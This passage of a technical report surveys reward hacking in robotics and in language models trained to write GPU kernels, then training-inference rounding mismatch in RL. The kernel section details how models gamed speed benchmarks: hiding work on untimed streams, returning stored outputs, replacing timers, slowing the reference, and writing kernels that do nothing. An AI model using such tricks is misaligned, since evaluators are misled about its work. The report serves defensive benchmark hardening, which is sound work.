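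A more obvious remedy is to smooth the commands after they leave the policy, where a safety filter would sit. Mysore and colleagues found this unreliable because a network trained without a smoothing filter has learned to control a machine that responds at once. In their small target task, one common filter caused a complete loss of control. Training with the filter worked on simple tasks if the network was also given its recent history, but the team could not make it work on the drone.

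### Heat that builds up after the episode ends

Even smooth commands can overheat a motor if they load it heavily for long enough. The Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot with 12 leg motors, shuts down when any one of them reaches about 86°C. In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for the Go2 with a widely used method. Carrying 5 kilograms on its back, the robot overheated after 19 minutes of walking at 1 metre per second, long before the battery was empty.

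Penalising high temperatures seems the natural solution, but an episode lasts only seconds while a motor takes tens of minutes to heat up. A simplified model of one motor shows the difficulty:

heat capacity × rate of warming = heat produced − g × (motor temperature − room temperature),

where g measures how easily heat escapes. The team estimated that warming one of these motors by 1°C takes 421 joules. An extra 10 watts for 20 seconds is 200 joules, so it warms the motor by less than half a degree. If the robot continues in the same way, however, the motor eventually settles at

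final temperature = room temperature + heat produced / g.

With g at 0.5 watts per degree, the extra 10 watts raises the final temperature by 20°C. The final temperature depends directly on the gait, but the current temperature is almost no help in judging whether the gait is sustainable.

Ségas and colleagues therefore penalised the predicted final temperature. Their full model covers all 12 motors and the robot's body, with heat flowing between them. They fitted it to two runs of more than four hours each, and on 21 other runs its average error was below 1°C. They measured electrical power as well as temperature, because many wrong models can fit the temperature data alone. A version fitted only to temperatures put the robot's idle power at 18 watts, but the measured figure was 44.

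The penalty also has to target the hottest motor, since one is enough to stop the robot. The team put temperatures on a scale where 40°C is 0 and 80°C is 1, then combined the 12 values as

penalty = (average of value²⁰)^(1/20).

Suppose one gait heats a single motor to 80°C and leaves the rest at 40°C, while another heats all 12 to 60°C. A plain average gives the first gait a penalty of 0.08 and the second 0.5, so the gait that is close to a shutdown is penalised less. The formula gives them 0.88 and 0.5. The team point out that penalising differences between motors would have a different loophole, because a policy could reduce the differences by heating the cool motors.

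Their model includes cooling from airflow, which increases with the robot's speed. To prevent reward hacking, they calculated this cooling from the commanded speed instead of the measured speed. Otherwise, a policy could presumably have lowered the predicted temperature by walking faster than instructed.

With the new penalty, the robot carried the same load for 174 minutes and 10 kilometres before the battery ran out. Its hottest motor stayed 14°C below the shutdown temperature, although the room was 4°C warmer than in the first test. The robot drew 142 watts instead of 244 and walked upright instead of crouching. Without a load, it completed 47 laps of a factory circuit with stairs and ramps, compared with 25 for the original policy.

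A much simpler change might have produced part of these large improvements. In simulation, with the 5-kilogram load and a 30°C room, the original policy's hottest motor was on course to reach 131°C. Adding an ordinary penalty on squared torque reduced this to 80°C, and the heat-aware penalty reduced it to 72°C. The tests on the real robot did not include the squared-torque policy, which might also have avoided a shutdown, though with little margin. Both penalties made the robot follow speed commands less closely on stairs.

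Earlier heat-aware policies responded to the current temperature. Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, simulated motor temperatures during training and penalised overheating. Ségas and colleagues report that the robot could then carry 3 kilograms for 27 minutes instead of 7. But it walked cautiously even when its motors were cool, which made steep slopes and stairs harder. To make the robot cautious only as its motors heat up, Wan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance*, trained a second policy that adjusts the first policy's commands according to motor temperature.

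Better cooling is the hardware remedy for overheating. Ségas and colleagues mention a humanoid that beat the human half-marathon record in April 2026 with liquid-cooled leg motors. However, cooling systems add weight, cost and power consumption.

### Simulated motors that break the rules

A simulator can also give a robot abilities that no real motor has. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter. Dharna and colleagues quote the researchers' explanation that agents could apply a force to themselves whether or not they were touching the ground. The seekers could therefore move forwards and carry the box with them, whereas a real robot standing on a box can only move forwards by pushing the box backwards.

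Box surfing was an exploit, since it helped the seekers win. It depended on a reward for finding hiders, shelters that blocked the normal routes, and an unrealistic model of movement. Allowing agents to push themselves only while on the floor would have prevented it. A policy that relied on surfing would be useless on a real robot.

In another case, from Lehman and colleagues' collection, an evolutionary algorithm searched for as many ways as possible for a robot arm to move a small box around a table. The researchers had disabled the gripper so that it could not open, and they expected the arm only to push the box. The algorithm found ways to strike the box with the gripper that forced the fingers apart, so that they closed around the box and held it.

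The restriction presumably removed the command to open the gripper but left the fingers able to move. Unlike surfing, this trick does not obviously violate physics, but a real gripper might jam or break if a robot tried it. Whether the trick counts as a failure depends on the aim, as with the humanoid that slid on its hips once researchers removed the minimum-height rule. If the researchers had disabled the gripper for safety, the trick would have defeated the precaution.

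### Do better sensors and finer control make reward hacking worse?

More precise hardware gives a policy more ways to perform its task, but also to exploit a faulty reward. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine deliberately imperfect rewards and scored the agents on a separate true reward. They varied the size of the neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

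| Simulated task | Faulty rewards tested | True reward fell | Behaviour changed suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling self-driving cars in traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Setting COVID restrictions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The Atari game Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Giving insulin to a diabetic patient | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one traffic task, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Cars controlled by small networks joined the motorway, which slowed the other traffic a little. Cars controlled by larger networks stopped on the slip road. Suppose 20 cars would all travel at 25 metres per second if one of them merged, but if that car stopped, the other 19 could travel at 30. Stopping it raises the average speed from 25 to 28.5 metres per second, even though its passengers never arrive.

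There is less evidence on hardware. Pan and colleagues varied the precision of control by rounding each car's acceleration to the nearest multiple of a chosen step. With finer steps, the faulty reward stayed about the same but the true reward fell. They tested sensor quality only in the COVID task, where more random testing gave the agent better information about infections. The faulty reward again hardly changed, and the true reward fell slightly. Each result comes from a single task, so neither establishes a general rule.

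Coarse control does not prevent saturation. Seyde and colleagues restricted controllers to two values per motor, the coarsest control possible, and every command was at a limit.

The results for larger networks are stronger but depend on what counts as the true reward. In the insulin task, the faulty reward measured only health risk, while the "true" one measured expected cost to a patient who is short of money. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but the extra insulin they used cost more than the avoided hospital visits saved. A patient who cared more about health than cost would not call that reward hacking. In Riverraid, a larger network improved the true score even under a faulty reward, because it flew the plane better.

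The sudden changes are a particular problem for engineers who upgrade a robot gradually. A reward that worked with a small network or coarse controls may fail after an upgrade, even if earlier results gave little warning. Pan and colleagues tried to detect such failures by comparing a new policy's actions with those of a trusted one. Their detectors did well on some tasks, but each did little better than guessing, or worse, on at least one task.

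## GPU programs rewarded for measured speed

Most large AI systems run on graphics processors, or GPUs. A kernel is a small GPU program that does one step of the work, such as multiplying two matrices. Few engineers can write fast kernels, so several teams have trained language models to write them, with measured speed as the reward. The models learned to write faster kernels, but also to hide work from the timer, return old answers and add kernels that did nothing.

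### Measuring a speed-up

KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, has 250 of these tasks. Each supplies a reference program written in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, and asks for a faster program with the same output. GPUs round their results, and a new program may add numbers in a different order, so the test accepts any output within a small tolerance. A program that passes earns a reward based on

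speed-up = running time of the reference / running time of the new program.

Reinforcement learning is attractive for this task because no person has to judge the result, but running time is hard to measure. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, trained a language model to write kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its GPUs. They found that identical programs had quite different running times, so they gave each test its own GPU, ran the two programs being compared in random order for 30 minutes, and used the median of seven averages. If a speed-up was above 3, or more than double the previous record, they measured it again on another GPU. These precautions deal with random errors, but not with a program that produces the same false reading every time.

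A huge speed-up doesn't prove cheating. One task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. The reference program performs a full matrix multiplication, including the zeros. The trained model's program legitimately avoids that work by multiplying each row by a single number, which is 64 times faster.

### Work on an untimed queue

A computer's main processor adds kernels to a queue, called a stream, without waiting for the GPU to finish each one. The GPU runs the kernels within a stream in order, but it can run several streams at once. To time a program, KernelBench put one marker in the main stream before the program's work and another after it, and the GPU recorded when it reached each marker. The GPU could reach the second marker before it had finished the work in other streams.

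Suppose the reference program takes 10 milliseconds. A new program does the same work just as slowly, but moves 9.5 milliseconds of it to a second stream. The GPU reaches the second marker after 0.5 milliseconds, so the new program appears 10/0.5 = 20 times faster. Its output can still pass the correctness check, because the test records the time and then waits for the whole GPU to finish.

Li and colleagues found that 82 of their 250 generated programs (32.8 percent) used this gap, producing an apparent overall speed-up of 18 times. They report that changing the model's instructions was not enough to stop it. Their fix makes the main stream wait for all the others before the GPU records the second marker. A program that really runs two independent 5-millisecond jobs side by side still gets credit for finishing in 5 milliseconds instead of 10. The final model's programs were on average 3.12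 times as fast as the references, with a median of 1.42.

Running work on an untimed stream is an exploit, since training reinforced it for the reward it earned. It is also an interaction failure, because it requires both a reward for measured time and a processor with several queues. With only one queue, the same timer would have been accurate.

### Reused, postponed and skipped work

Other programs in the same project avoided the work instead of hiding it. Some reduced the sizes specified in the task, so there was less to compute. Some stored each result under the memory address of its input and returned the stored result whenever that address was used again. The correctness check should reject the stored result when a new input occupies the old address, but in a few cases it was within the check's tolerance.

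This can easily happen when the output hardly depends on the input. Suppose the task is to average a million random numbers between 0 and 1, with a tolerance of 0.001. The averages of two different inputs differ by less than that almost 99 percent of the time, so an old answer would usually pass. A program that always returned 0.5 would pass even more often.

Another trick was to postpone the multiplication until after the timer had stopped. The program returned an object that held only the inputs, and it multiplied them only when the correctness check examined the object. After GitHub users discovered this, Li and colleagues required every output to be an ordinary block of numbers already in the GPU's memory when the timer stopped.

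The test can also expose the correct answer to the program being tested. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) reports that KernelBench ran the reference program first, and that the new program then received the same memory for its output, with the correct answer still in it. A program that computed only part of the output could therefore pass. Running the new program before the reference fixed the problem.

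NVIDIA researchers met many of the same exploits when they built a newer benchmark of 235 tasks taken from 124 AI models. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, describe how they had AI agents improve the reference programs over several rounds, to provide strong programs for later entrants to beat. They rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5 percent of the total, for these reasons:

| Exploit | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
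|---|---|---|
| Calculating at a lower precision than the task required | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replacing the timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
| Hiding work on an untimed stream | 100 | 2.5% |
| Reusing a stored output | 67 | 1.6% |
| Other (the remainder) | 29 | 0.7% |

The last row includes programs that stopped doing the calculation once they had passed the first correctness check. The table includes only exploits that the checks caught, so the real rate may have been higher. In each new round, the agents could build on any solution that the checks had accepted, so an undetected exploit could have spread without further training.

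One rejected program recorded a sequence of GPU operations to replay them quickly. The recording run calculated the right answer and left it in the output memory. But the program had put its kernel on the wrong stream, so the recording was empty and each timed replay did nothing. Lin and colleagues classify this as a sophisticated exploit, but a programmer could make the same mistake by accident and get an equally high score.

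The company Makora found a different set of hacks when it trained OpenAI's GPT-5 to write kernels in Triton, a GPU language based on Python. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, list six types:

- calling the standard PyTorch operation instead of writing a kernel
- calling the standard operation and then running a kernel that only copies the result
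- running a kernel that adds zero or multiplies by one
- running a real kernel and discarding its output
- writing a kernel but putting it behind a condition that is never met
- writing a kernel and never calling it.

None of these gives a false time. They pay because a program earns a good reward for being correct at ordinary speed. The reward for a correct program is

1 / (1 + e^−(speed-up − 0.8)),

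which is 0.55 for a program exactly as fast as the one it is compared with. Doubling the speed raises the reward only to 0.77, and no speed-up can raise it above 1. This formula gives a model less reason to fake an enormous speed-up than Li and colleagues' does, but it leaves a large reward for pretending to have written a kernel.

### Why hacks spread when honest answers are rare

Baronio and colleagues saw hacking most often in their early experiments, with smaller models. A correct program received a reward of 0.3 plus its speed-up over a reference program, and an incorrect one received 0. A model with 7 billion parameters often copied the reference, or wrapped a broken kernel in code that ran the reference whenever the kernel failed. A copy is correct and runs as fast as the reference, which counts as a speed-up of 1, so it receives 1.3.

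They trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization, which compares the answers to a question with each other, and when the model had a single try at each program they generated 16 answers per task. If one of n answers earns any positive reward r and the others earn nothing, the mean is r/n and the standard deviation is r√(n − 1)/n. The advantage of the successful answer is therefore

(r − r/n) / (r√(n − 1)/n) = √(n − 1).

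For 16 answers this is √15, or about 3.87. The reward r cancels out, so a copy changes the policy as much as an excellent kernel would have. The size of the change depends on the other answers' rewards. The table shows the advantage of one copy in three invented groups, where each honest kernel has a speed-up of 1.5 and so earns a reward of 1.8.

| The other 15 answers | Advantage of the copy |
|---|---|
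| All fail | +3.87 |
| 7 fail, 8 are honest kernels | +0.36 |
| All are honest kernels | −3.87 |

A model will therefore learn to copy if it seldom writes a working kernel, but not if it usually succeeds. Baronio and colleagues switched to a stronger model with 32 billion parameters, but it still cheated on tasks that combined several operations. It wrote kernels for the easy operations and left the one that needed the most computation to PyTorch. They then gave zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch operations or contained certain Python keywords the hacks relied on. Rules like these are crude because legitimate programs also use those keywords.

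The arithmetic is certain, but Baronio and colleagues offer it only as a likely explanation for the hacking. The stronger model may also have been less likely to copy from the start, and no experiment separated the two effects.

A fake speed-up harms training even when every program in the group gives correct answers. Suppose the reward is the speed-up, and 14 programs score 1, one has a real speed-up of 1.5, and one has a fake speed-up of 18. The group's mean is 2.09, so the fake gets an advantage of +3.87 and the real improvement gets −0.14. Training therefore makes the real improvement less likely.

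Li and colleagues tried to prevent single rewards from dominating by limiting each one to 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. However, Group Relative Policy Optimization then divides by the standard deviation again. If the limit uses the mean and standard deviation of the same group, the fake in this example still has an advantage of 3.86. The limit would be more effective if it used the mean and standard deviation of all the rewards in training, but *CUDA-L1* says only that these figures describe "the reward distribution".

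### Hardening the test

Many of these exploits were possible because the submitted program ran in the same process as the test. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a KernelBench test that read the time from an ordinary Python function. A submission could replace this function with one that always returned zero, and the test then reported an infinite speed-up. Lin and colleagues guard against this by checking that the timing functions are still at the same memory addresses after each run. Running the timer in a separate process would prevent submissions from altering it.

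Even with a perfect timer, a submission can get a false speed-up by slowing down the reference program. One of Zhong and colleagues' AI agents found the reference in memory and made it multiply extra matrices before each timed run, for an apparent speed-up of 93,862 times. The reference therefore also needs to run in its own process.

Fresh inputs are the usual defence against stored answers. Lin and colleagues copy the inputs to a new memory address before every timed run, so a program can't recognise them by address. But the copies hold the same values, so a program could still recognise them by their contents. To catch such cases, a language model reads every submission before it runs. Some submissions contained compiled machine code stored as text, so reading the source alone would not show what they do.

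Tehrani and colleagues also combine an automatic check with a language model that reads the code. The automatic check starts where the program starts, follows every name used in the code, and gives zero reward if it never reaches a kernel. This catches a kernel that nothing calls, but not one that only adds zero. The check would also pass a kernel behind a condition that is never met, because it follows names without running the program. Catching those two cases depends on the language model's judgement.

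A physical limit provides an independent check. No program can finish faster than the GPU can do the arithmetic or move the data, so Lin and colleagues calculate

minimum time = the larger of (operations / operations per second) and (bytes moved / bytes per second).

For one task the calculated minimum time is 0.06 milliseconds, so a measured time of 0.02 milliseconds would trigger a review. This check misses a fake speed-up that stays above the minimum, and such a speed-up can be large. Some programs in the tests were 10 times faster than the reference and still more than 10 times slower than the minimum. A legitimate program can also beat the minimum, because the calculation uses only the sizes of the inputs and doesn't account for shortcuts that particular values might allow.

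These defences also restrict honest programmers. SOL-ExecBench bans the use of multiple streams, although running independent jobs in parallel is a normal way to save time. Lin and colleagues consider the ban acceptable because large kernels for language models seldom gain much from multiple streams.

All the checks so far cover known exploits. Zhong and colleagues automated the search for new ones. One AI agent, the hacker, tries to pass the test without doing the task. A second agent then repairs the test, and the repair is accepted only if a legitimate solution passes the repaired test. The cycle repeats until the hacker fails or the rounds reach a set limit. The hacker is allowed to read the test's code, which made a big difference. In 49 attempts without the code, no agent came up with the idea of slowing down the reference.

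The team ran this process with Gemini 3 Flash and then attacked the repaired KernelBench test with stronger models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, when given instructions for published exploits, had a success rate of 62 percent on the original test and zero on the repaired one. Without instructions, the rate fell from 76 percent to zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 61 percent to zero for Claude Opus 4.7. This is strong evidence for the method, though two models' failure to find an exploit does not prove that none is left.

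KernelBench was also a favourable case because many of its tasks share one test, so repairing the test for one task protects the others. On Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the success rate of published exploits fell only from 50 to 39 percent.

As a side effect, one of the repairs blocked a standard PyTorch function for compiling CUDA code, the one Baronio and colleagues had told their model to use. The team did not notice during the process because they had checked the KernelBench repairs against the reference solution, which did not need that function. On Terminal Bench, they had a language model solve the task from scratch after each repair, which takes more compute but tries a wider range of legitimate solutions.

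### Is lower precision a hack?

Calculating at lower precision was the most common reason for rejection in SOL-ExecBench, and it is also the most debatable. A typical program converts 32-bit inputs to 16 bits, does the arithmetic, and converts the result back. Without these cases, the rejection rate would have been about 8 percent instead of 14.5 percent.

AI engineers often choose low precision deliberately, and 33 of the benchmark's tasks use 8-bit or 4-bit formats. If the tolerance is the amount of error the user will accept, a faster program that stays within it has done what the user asked. But when a task specifies 32-bit arithmetic, the precision is already set, and the tolerance may be there only to allow for rounding differences from adding numbers in a different order. Tests also cover only chosen inputs, so a program that calculates in float16 could pass and later overflow on real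 data with larger numbers.

Lin and colleagues take a middle position, allowing lower precision inside a program if the input and output formats match and the result meets a tight tolerance. The tolerance then determines what counts as cheating, and the boundary can be rather arbitrary. Tehrani and colleagues, for example, accept errors below 0.001. Rounding to float16 changes an output near 1 by at most 0.0005, so it passes. An output near 10 can change by 0.004, so it may fail, even though the error is proportionally no larger.

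A better way to settle the question is to test the kernel inside the application that will use it. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) did this for 31 tasks, based on changes developers had made to PyTorch and to two systems for running language models. It tested each kernel by itself, then checked whether the language model still answered as accurately as before and ran at no less than 98 percent of its previous speed.

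On average, the five models tested wrote kernels that passed all the separate tests in 43 percent of tasks, but they succeeded on every measure in only 19 percent. Fewer than half of the kernels that passed the separate tests preserved the language model's accuracy. These shares are rough because each model had only about ten such kernels.

In one case, the developers' kernel added partial sums in a fixed order, while the generated kernel added them in whatever order the GPU finished them. The generated kernel's output therefore varied slightly between runs, and it also rounded the sums differently. Each difference was tiny, and the kernel passed every test when tested on its own. But the language model used it in dozens of layers for thousands of steps, and the model's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell. This was a fault, since the changed rounding did not increase the kernel's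 reward.

Huang and colleagues argue that whole-application tests also prevent the usual exploits. A separate program measures the time from request to answer, so the measurement includes work on every stream, and a stale result would soon spoil the calculations that depend on it. The argument is convincing for hidden streams, but they did not have anyone attack the benchmark to test it. Passing such a test also doesn't show that a kernel is suitable for every use. A rounding error that is harmless in a short answer from one model could matter in a longer answer, or in a model that runs the kernel in more layers.

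## Rounding errors in the training of language models

A GPU kernel that rounds its sums slightly differently can lower a language model's test scores, as one of the generated kernels in the previous section did. Rounding can do more damage during reinforcement learning, because one program usually generates the model's answers while another calculates the updates, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same text. A model may improve for hundreds of steps and then lose most of what it learned. Engineers have prevented this by using a more precise number format, making both programs round in the same places, and reweighting the training data.

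### Two programs for one model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token depends on all the earlier ones, so writing is slow. *FP8-RL* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites a system in which writing took about 80 percent of the time in each round of training. Developers therefore use an inference engine, a program such as vLLM that is designed to write many answers at once. The answers, called rollouts, then go to a training engine, which calculates how to change the weights. The training engine already has the complete text, so it can process all the tokens in parallel.

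Both engines load the same weights and follow the same formulas, but they use different kernels, which may add numbers in a different order. The order can vary even within one engine, because a GPU may divide up its sums differently when it has more answers to process.

The engines may also round at different points. For example, a program that computes 256 + 1 − 256 in bfloat16 and rounds after every operation gets 0, because 256 + 1 rounds to 256. A program that keeps the intermediate result in 32 bits and rounds only at the end gets 1.

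Most of the resulting differences in probability are tiny, but a few are large. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B, one of Alibaba's open models. The inference engine generated "The problem states that". With the same weights and preceding text, the training engine's most likely continuation after "states" was a colon and a new line, with a probability of 0.56. Researchers call these differences the training-inference mismatch.

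### The importance ratio and the clip

A training engine often takes several steps on one batch of rollouts. After the first step the weights have changed, so the batch no longer represents what the model would write. The importance ratio corrects for this by comparing each token's new probability with its old one:

update ratio = training engine's probability with new weights / training engine's probability with old weights.

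A token that has become 1.2 times as likely then counts 1.2 times as much. PPO and Group Relative Policy Optimization also limit this ratio. For each token they maximise the smaller of

ratio × advantage and clip(ratio) × advantage,

where the clip replaces any ratio outside a set range with the nearest end of that range. Ke, Cai and Wang (2026), in *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, use a range of 0.8 to 1.28. If a token's advantage is positive, raising its ratio above 1.28 brings no further gain. If the advantage is negative, lowering the ratio below 0.8 brings none. The purpose is to keep the policy close to the one that produced the data.

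However, this ratio takes both probabilities from the training engine, although the inference engine chose the token. Before the first step it equals 1, however much the engines disagree. Suppose the inference engine gave a token a probability of 0.5, the training engine gave it 0.25, and an update raises the second figure to 0.30. The update ratio is 0.30/0.25 = 1.2, which is within the range. Measured against the 0.5 that determined how often the token appeared in the data, the ratio is only 0.6. The clip never acts on the missing factor,

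mismatch ratio = training engine's probability with old weights / inference engine's probability with old weights,

which is 0.5 in this example.

The obvious fix is to put the inference engine's probability in the denominator. The ratio then starts at 0.5, before the policy has changed. If the token's advantage is negative, 0.5 is already below the limit of 0.8, so the clip blocks an update that should have gone ahead. The clip now acts on a ratio that combines the effects of rounding error and learning, and it cannot separate them.

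### How small gaps add up

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so differences in log-probability add up across tokens. Suppose two engines' log-probabilities differ by 0.001 at each of 8,000 tokens. If every difference has the same sign, the total is 8, and one engine gives the answer a probability e⁸ (about 3,000) times the other's. If the signs are random, the differences mostly cancel, and the total has a standard deviation of 0.001 × √8,000 ≈ 0.09, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.09.

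Real gaps do not cancel completely, because the inference engine chooses the tokens. Suppose two tokens are equally likely according to the training engine, but the inference engine gives them 0.51 and 0.49. The overrated token appears slightly more often, so the average gap is

0.51 × log(0.51/0.50) + 0.49 × log(0.49/0.50) ≈ 0.0002

instead of zero. (This average is the KL divergence, the measure that developers also penalise to keep a model near its original.) Over 8,000 such tokens it comes to 1.6.

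Ke and colleagues measured the gap over whole answers from three models. The mean gap was 3.65, equivalent to a factor of 38, for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model whose answers averaged about 5,600 tokens. It was 3.80, a factor of 45, for Qwen3-1.7B, and 0.40, a factor of 1.5, for Qwen3-8B-Base, whose answers were much shorter.

### Training without the mismatch

Training can also collapse because of poor settings or a bad reward, so a large gap between the training and inference engines' probabilities does not prove that the gap caused the collapse. To separate these causes, *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* introduced VeXact, an inference engine that uses the same model code and kernels as the training engine. VeXact also keeps the order of addition the same regardless of the number of answers. Together,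 these choices make the two engines' probabilities match to the last bit.

The team first used REINFORCE without clipping and changed only the inference engine between runs. With vLLM, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-30B-A3B improved until step 280. Its training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its reward on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the same model continued to improve, reaching a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME reward of 0.534. This is strong evidence that the mismatch can cause a collapse by itself.

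The clip did not prevent the failure in a test with Qwen3-1.7B and Group Relative Policy Optimization. The VeXact run kept its training reward at about 0.93. With vLLM and the usual update ratio, the reward fell from 0.87 to 0.40 in the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to almost zero after about step 1,665. Measures of policy change based on that ratio stayed nearly flat for the first 700 steps, so an engineer watching them would have had no warning. When the ratio's denominator used the inference engine's probability, the reward fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. Runs with other random seeds and a Llama model supported the same conclusion.

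Changing the denominator is not enough because the training engine still calculates the gradient from its own probabilities, and an update that improves them may not improve what the inference engine writes. The VeXact team tested this explanation on the first ten steps of training on school mathematics problems. For 17.3 percent of tokens, the log-probability fell when the advantage was positive or rose when it was negative. With VeXact, the log-probability moved in the right direction for every token.

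In this report's terms, the collapse is a fault rather than an exploit, although the paper says that the optimiser "exploits numerical artifacts" in the training engine. An exploit has to earn reward, which depends only on the answers that the inference engine writes, and in these runs the reward fell. None of the other experiments on the mismatch described here found a model that earned more reward through rounding errors either.

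### Float16 instead of bfloat16

Changing the number format is one way to reduce the mismatch. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* that bfloat16 (BF16) and float16 (FP16) divide their 16 bits differently. The table's count of fraction bits excludes the leading 1, which neither format stores.

| | bfloat16 | float16 |
|---|---|---|
| Stored fraction bits | 7 | 10 |
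| Exponent bits | 8 | 5 |
| Next number above 1 | 1.0078 | 1.00098 |
| Largest number | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 65,504 |
| Smallest positive number at full precision | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

Developers had adopted bfloat16 because its wide range makes the initial training of large models easier. In float16, a gradient of 0.00000001 rounds to zero. An older technique called loss scaling avoids this by multiplying the training objective, and therefore every gradient, by a large number, then dividing the gradients by the same number before the update. With a factor of 65,536, that gradient becomes about 0.00066, which float16 can store. Standard software adjusts the factor automatically, so switching formats takes only a few lines of code.

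The three extra fraction bits make float16 eight times as precise as bfloat16. They made the mismatch over whole answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B about 24 times smaller. The model's mathematics scores were similar in bfloat16, float16 and 32 bits, so coarse rounding did no noticeable harm when the model only had to answer questions. It became a problem when reinforcement learning combined it with two different engines, which makes the collapse an interaction failure.

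For their main test, Qi and colleagues selected 1,460 mathematics problems that the untrained model solved between 20 and 80 percent of the time. A sound training method should eventually bring the model to nearly 100 percent accuracy on such problems. They ran each method in two software frameworks, VeRL and Oat, in case a bug in one of them affected the results.

In bfloat16, ordinary Group Relative Policy Optimization peaked at 73 percent in VeRL and 84 percent in Oat, then collapsed. Reweighting individual tokens to correct the mismatch raised the peaks to 82 and 88 percent but only delayed the collapse. Training with a correction based on whole answers was stable but slow, and reached at most 95 percent. In float16, even a simple policy-gradient method reached 99 percent, and the differences between methods almost disappeared. On the 2024 AIME problems, the simple method in float16 scored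 39 percent, compared with 34 percent for the stable bfloat16 run.

In another comparison, training stayed in bfloat16 and only the inference engine changed, to 32-bit precision. Training became fully stable, but generation was nearly three times slower. Float16 also did better than bfloat16 with a 14-billion-parameter model, a mixture-of-experts model and a model based on Llama, whose bfloat16 run became unstable after about 150 steps. Float16's small range could still cause overflow in extremely large models, but Qi and colleagues regard this as a solvable engineering problem.

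### Why mixture-of-experts models suffer more

In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a set of small networks called experts. A router scores the experts for each token, and only the few with the highest scores process it. This saves computation, but it can turn a tiny rounding difference into a large one. Suppose the lowest-scoring expert selected in the inference engine scores 2.001 and the next expert scores 2.000. If rounding reverses their order in the training engine, that engine uses a different expert for the same token.

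*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang et al., 2025) compared two engines' routing choices on Qwen3-30B-A3B's answers to 2,048 mathematics problems. About 10 percent of the routers chose different experts, and 94 percent of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. The KL divergence between the engines was 0.0015 per token, compared with 0.00064 for Qwen3-8B, which has no router. Tokens whose probability differed by more than a factor of 2 were about ten times as common as with Qwen3-8B.

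Their solution, Rollout Routing Replay, records which experts the inference engine used for each token and makes the training engine use the same ones. The training engine still calculates how much weight each expert gets:

weight of expert i = e^(training score of i) / sum of e^(training score) over the recorded experts.

Replay fixes only the choice of experts. The weights still depend on the router's scores, so the router can continue to learn. Replay reduced the KL divergence to 0.00075, close to that of the model without a router, and slowed training by 3.45 percent. Ma and colleagues report that it prevented collapses and did better than earlier corrections. It does not remove the ordinary rounding differences, so it complements a finer number format.

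### Eight-bit generation and reweighting

Some developers accept a larger mismatch in return for speed. Qiu and colleagues at NVIDIA generated rollouts in an 8-bit format, FP8, while training in bfloat16. Their version of FP8 has only 3 fraction bits, so the next number above 1 is 1.125, and the largest number is 448. They divided the weights into blocks of 128 by 128 and gave each block its own scale factor to make good use of this small range. Generation became 10 to 20 percent faster for an 8-billion-parameter model and 30 to 50 percent faster for a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts.

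Without a correction, the 8-billion-parameter model became noticeably less accurate than one trained entirely in bfloat16. To prevent this, the team multiplied each token's update by

min(mismatch ratio, 2).

If the inference engine writes a token twice as often as the training engine's probabilities imply, that token has a mismatch ratio of 0.5 and counts half as much. With this reweighting, 8-bit generation matched the accuracy of bfloat16. In the mixture of experts, running the routers in 8 bits gave the largest mismatch. Leaving them in bfloat16 removed most of the extra mismatch, and raising them to 32 bits gave little further improvement.

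The cap of 2 is needed because exact reweighting can be worse than no reweighting. If the training engine gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the inference engine gives it 0.001, exact reweighting would count the token 500 times. *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that such extreme ratios are much more common in mixture-of-experts models, especially when the engines choose different experts in many layers. For one trained model, the paper's theoretical bound on the error was more than 20 times higher with exact reweighting than without correction.

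A fixed cap also treats tokens unevenly. Suppose the odds of a token are three times as high in the training engine as in the inference engine. If the training engine's probability is 0.5, the inference engine's is 0.25 and the ratio is 2. If the training engine's probability is 0.99, the same difference in odds gives a ratio of only 1.02. A cap of 2 would therefore catch large differences in odds mainly on uncertain tokens. Yu and colleagues instead use a cap of 1 + λ(1 − p), where p is the training engine's probability and λ is a constant. With λ = 1, the cap is 1.5 when p is 0.5 and 1.01 when p is 0.99. On three mixture-of-experts models, this cap gave the highest average score of the corrections they compared.

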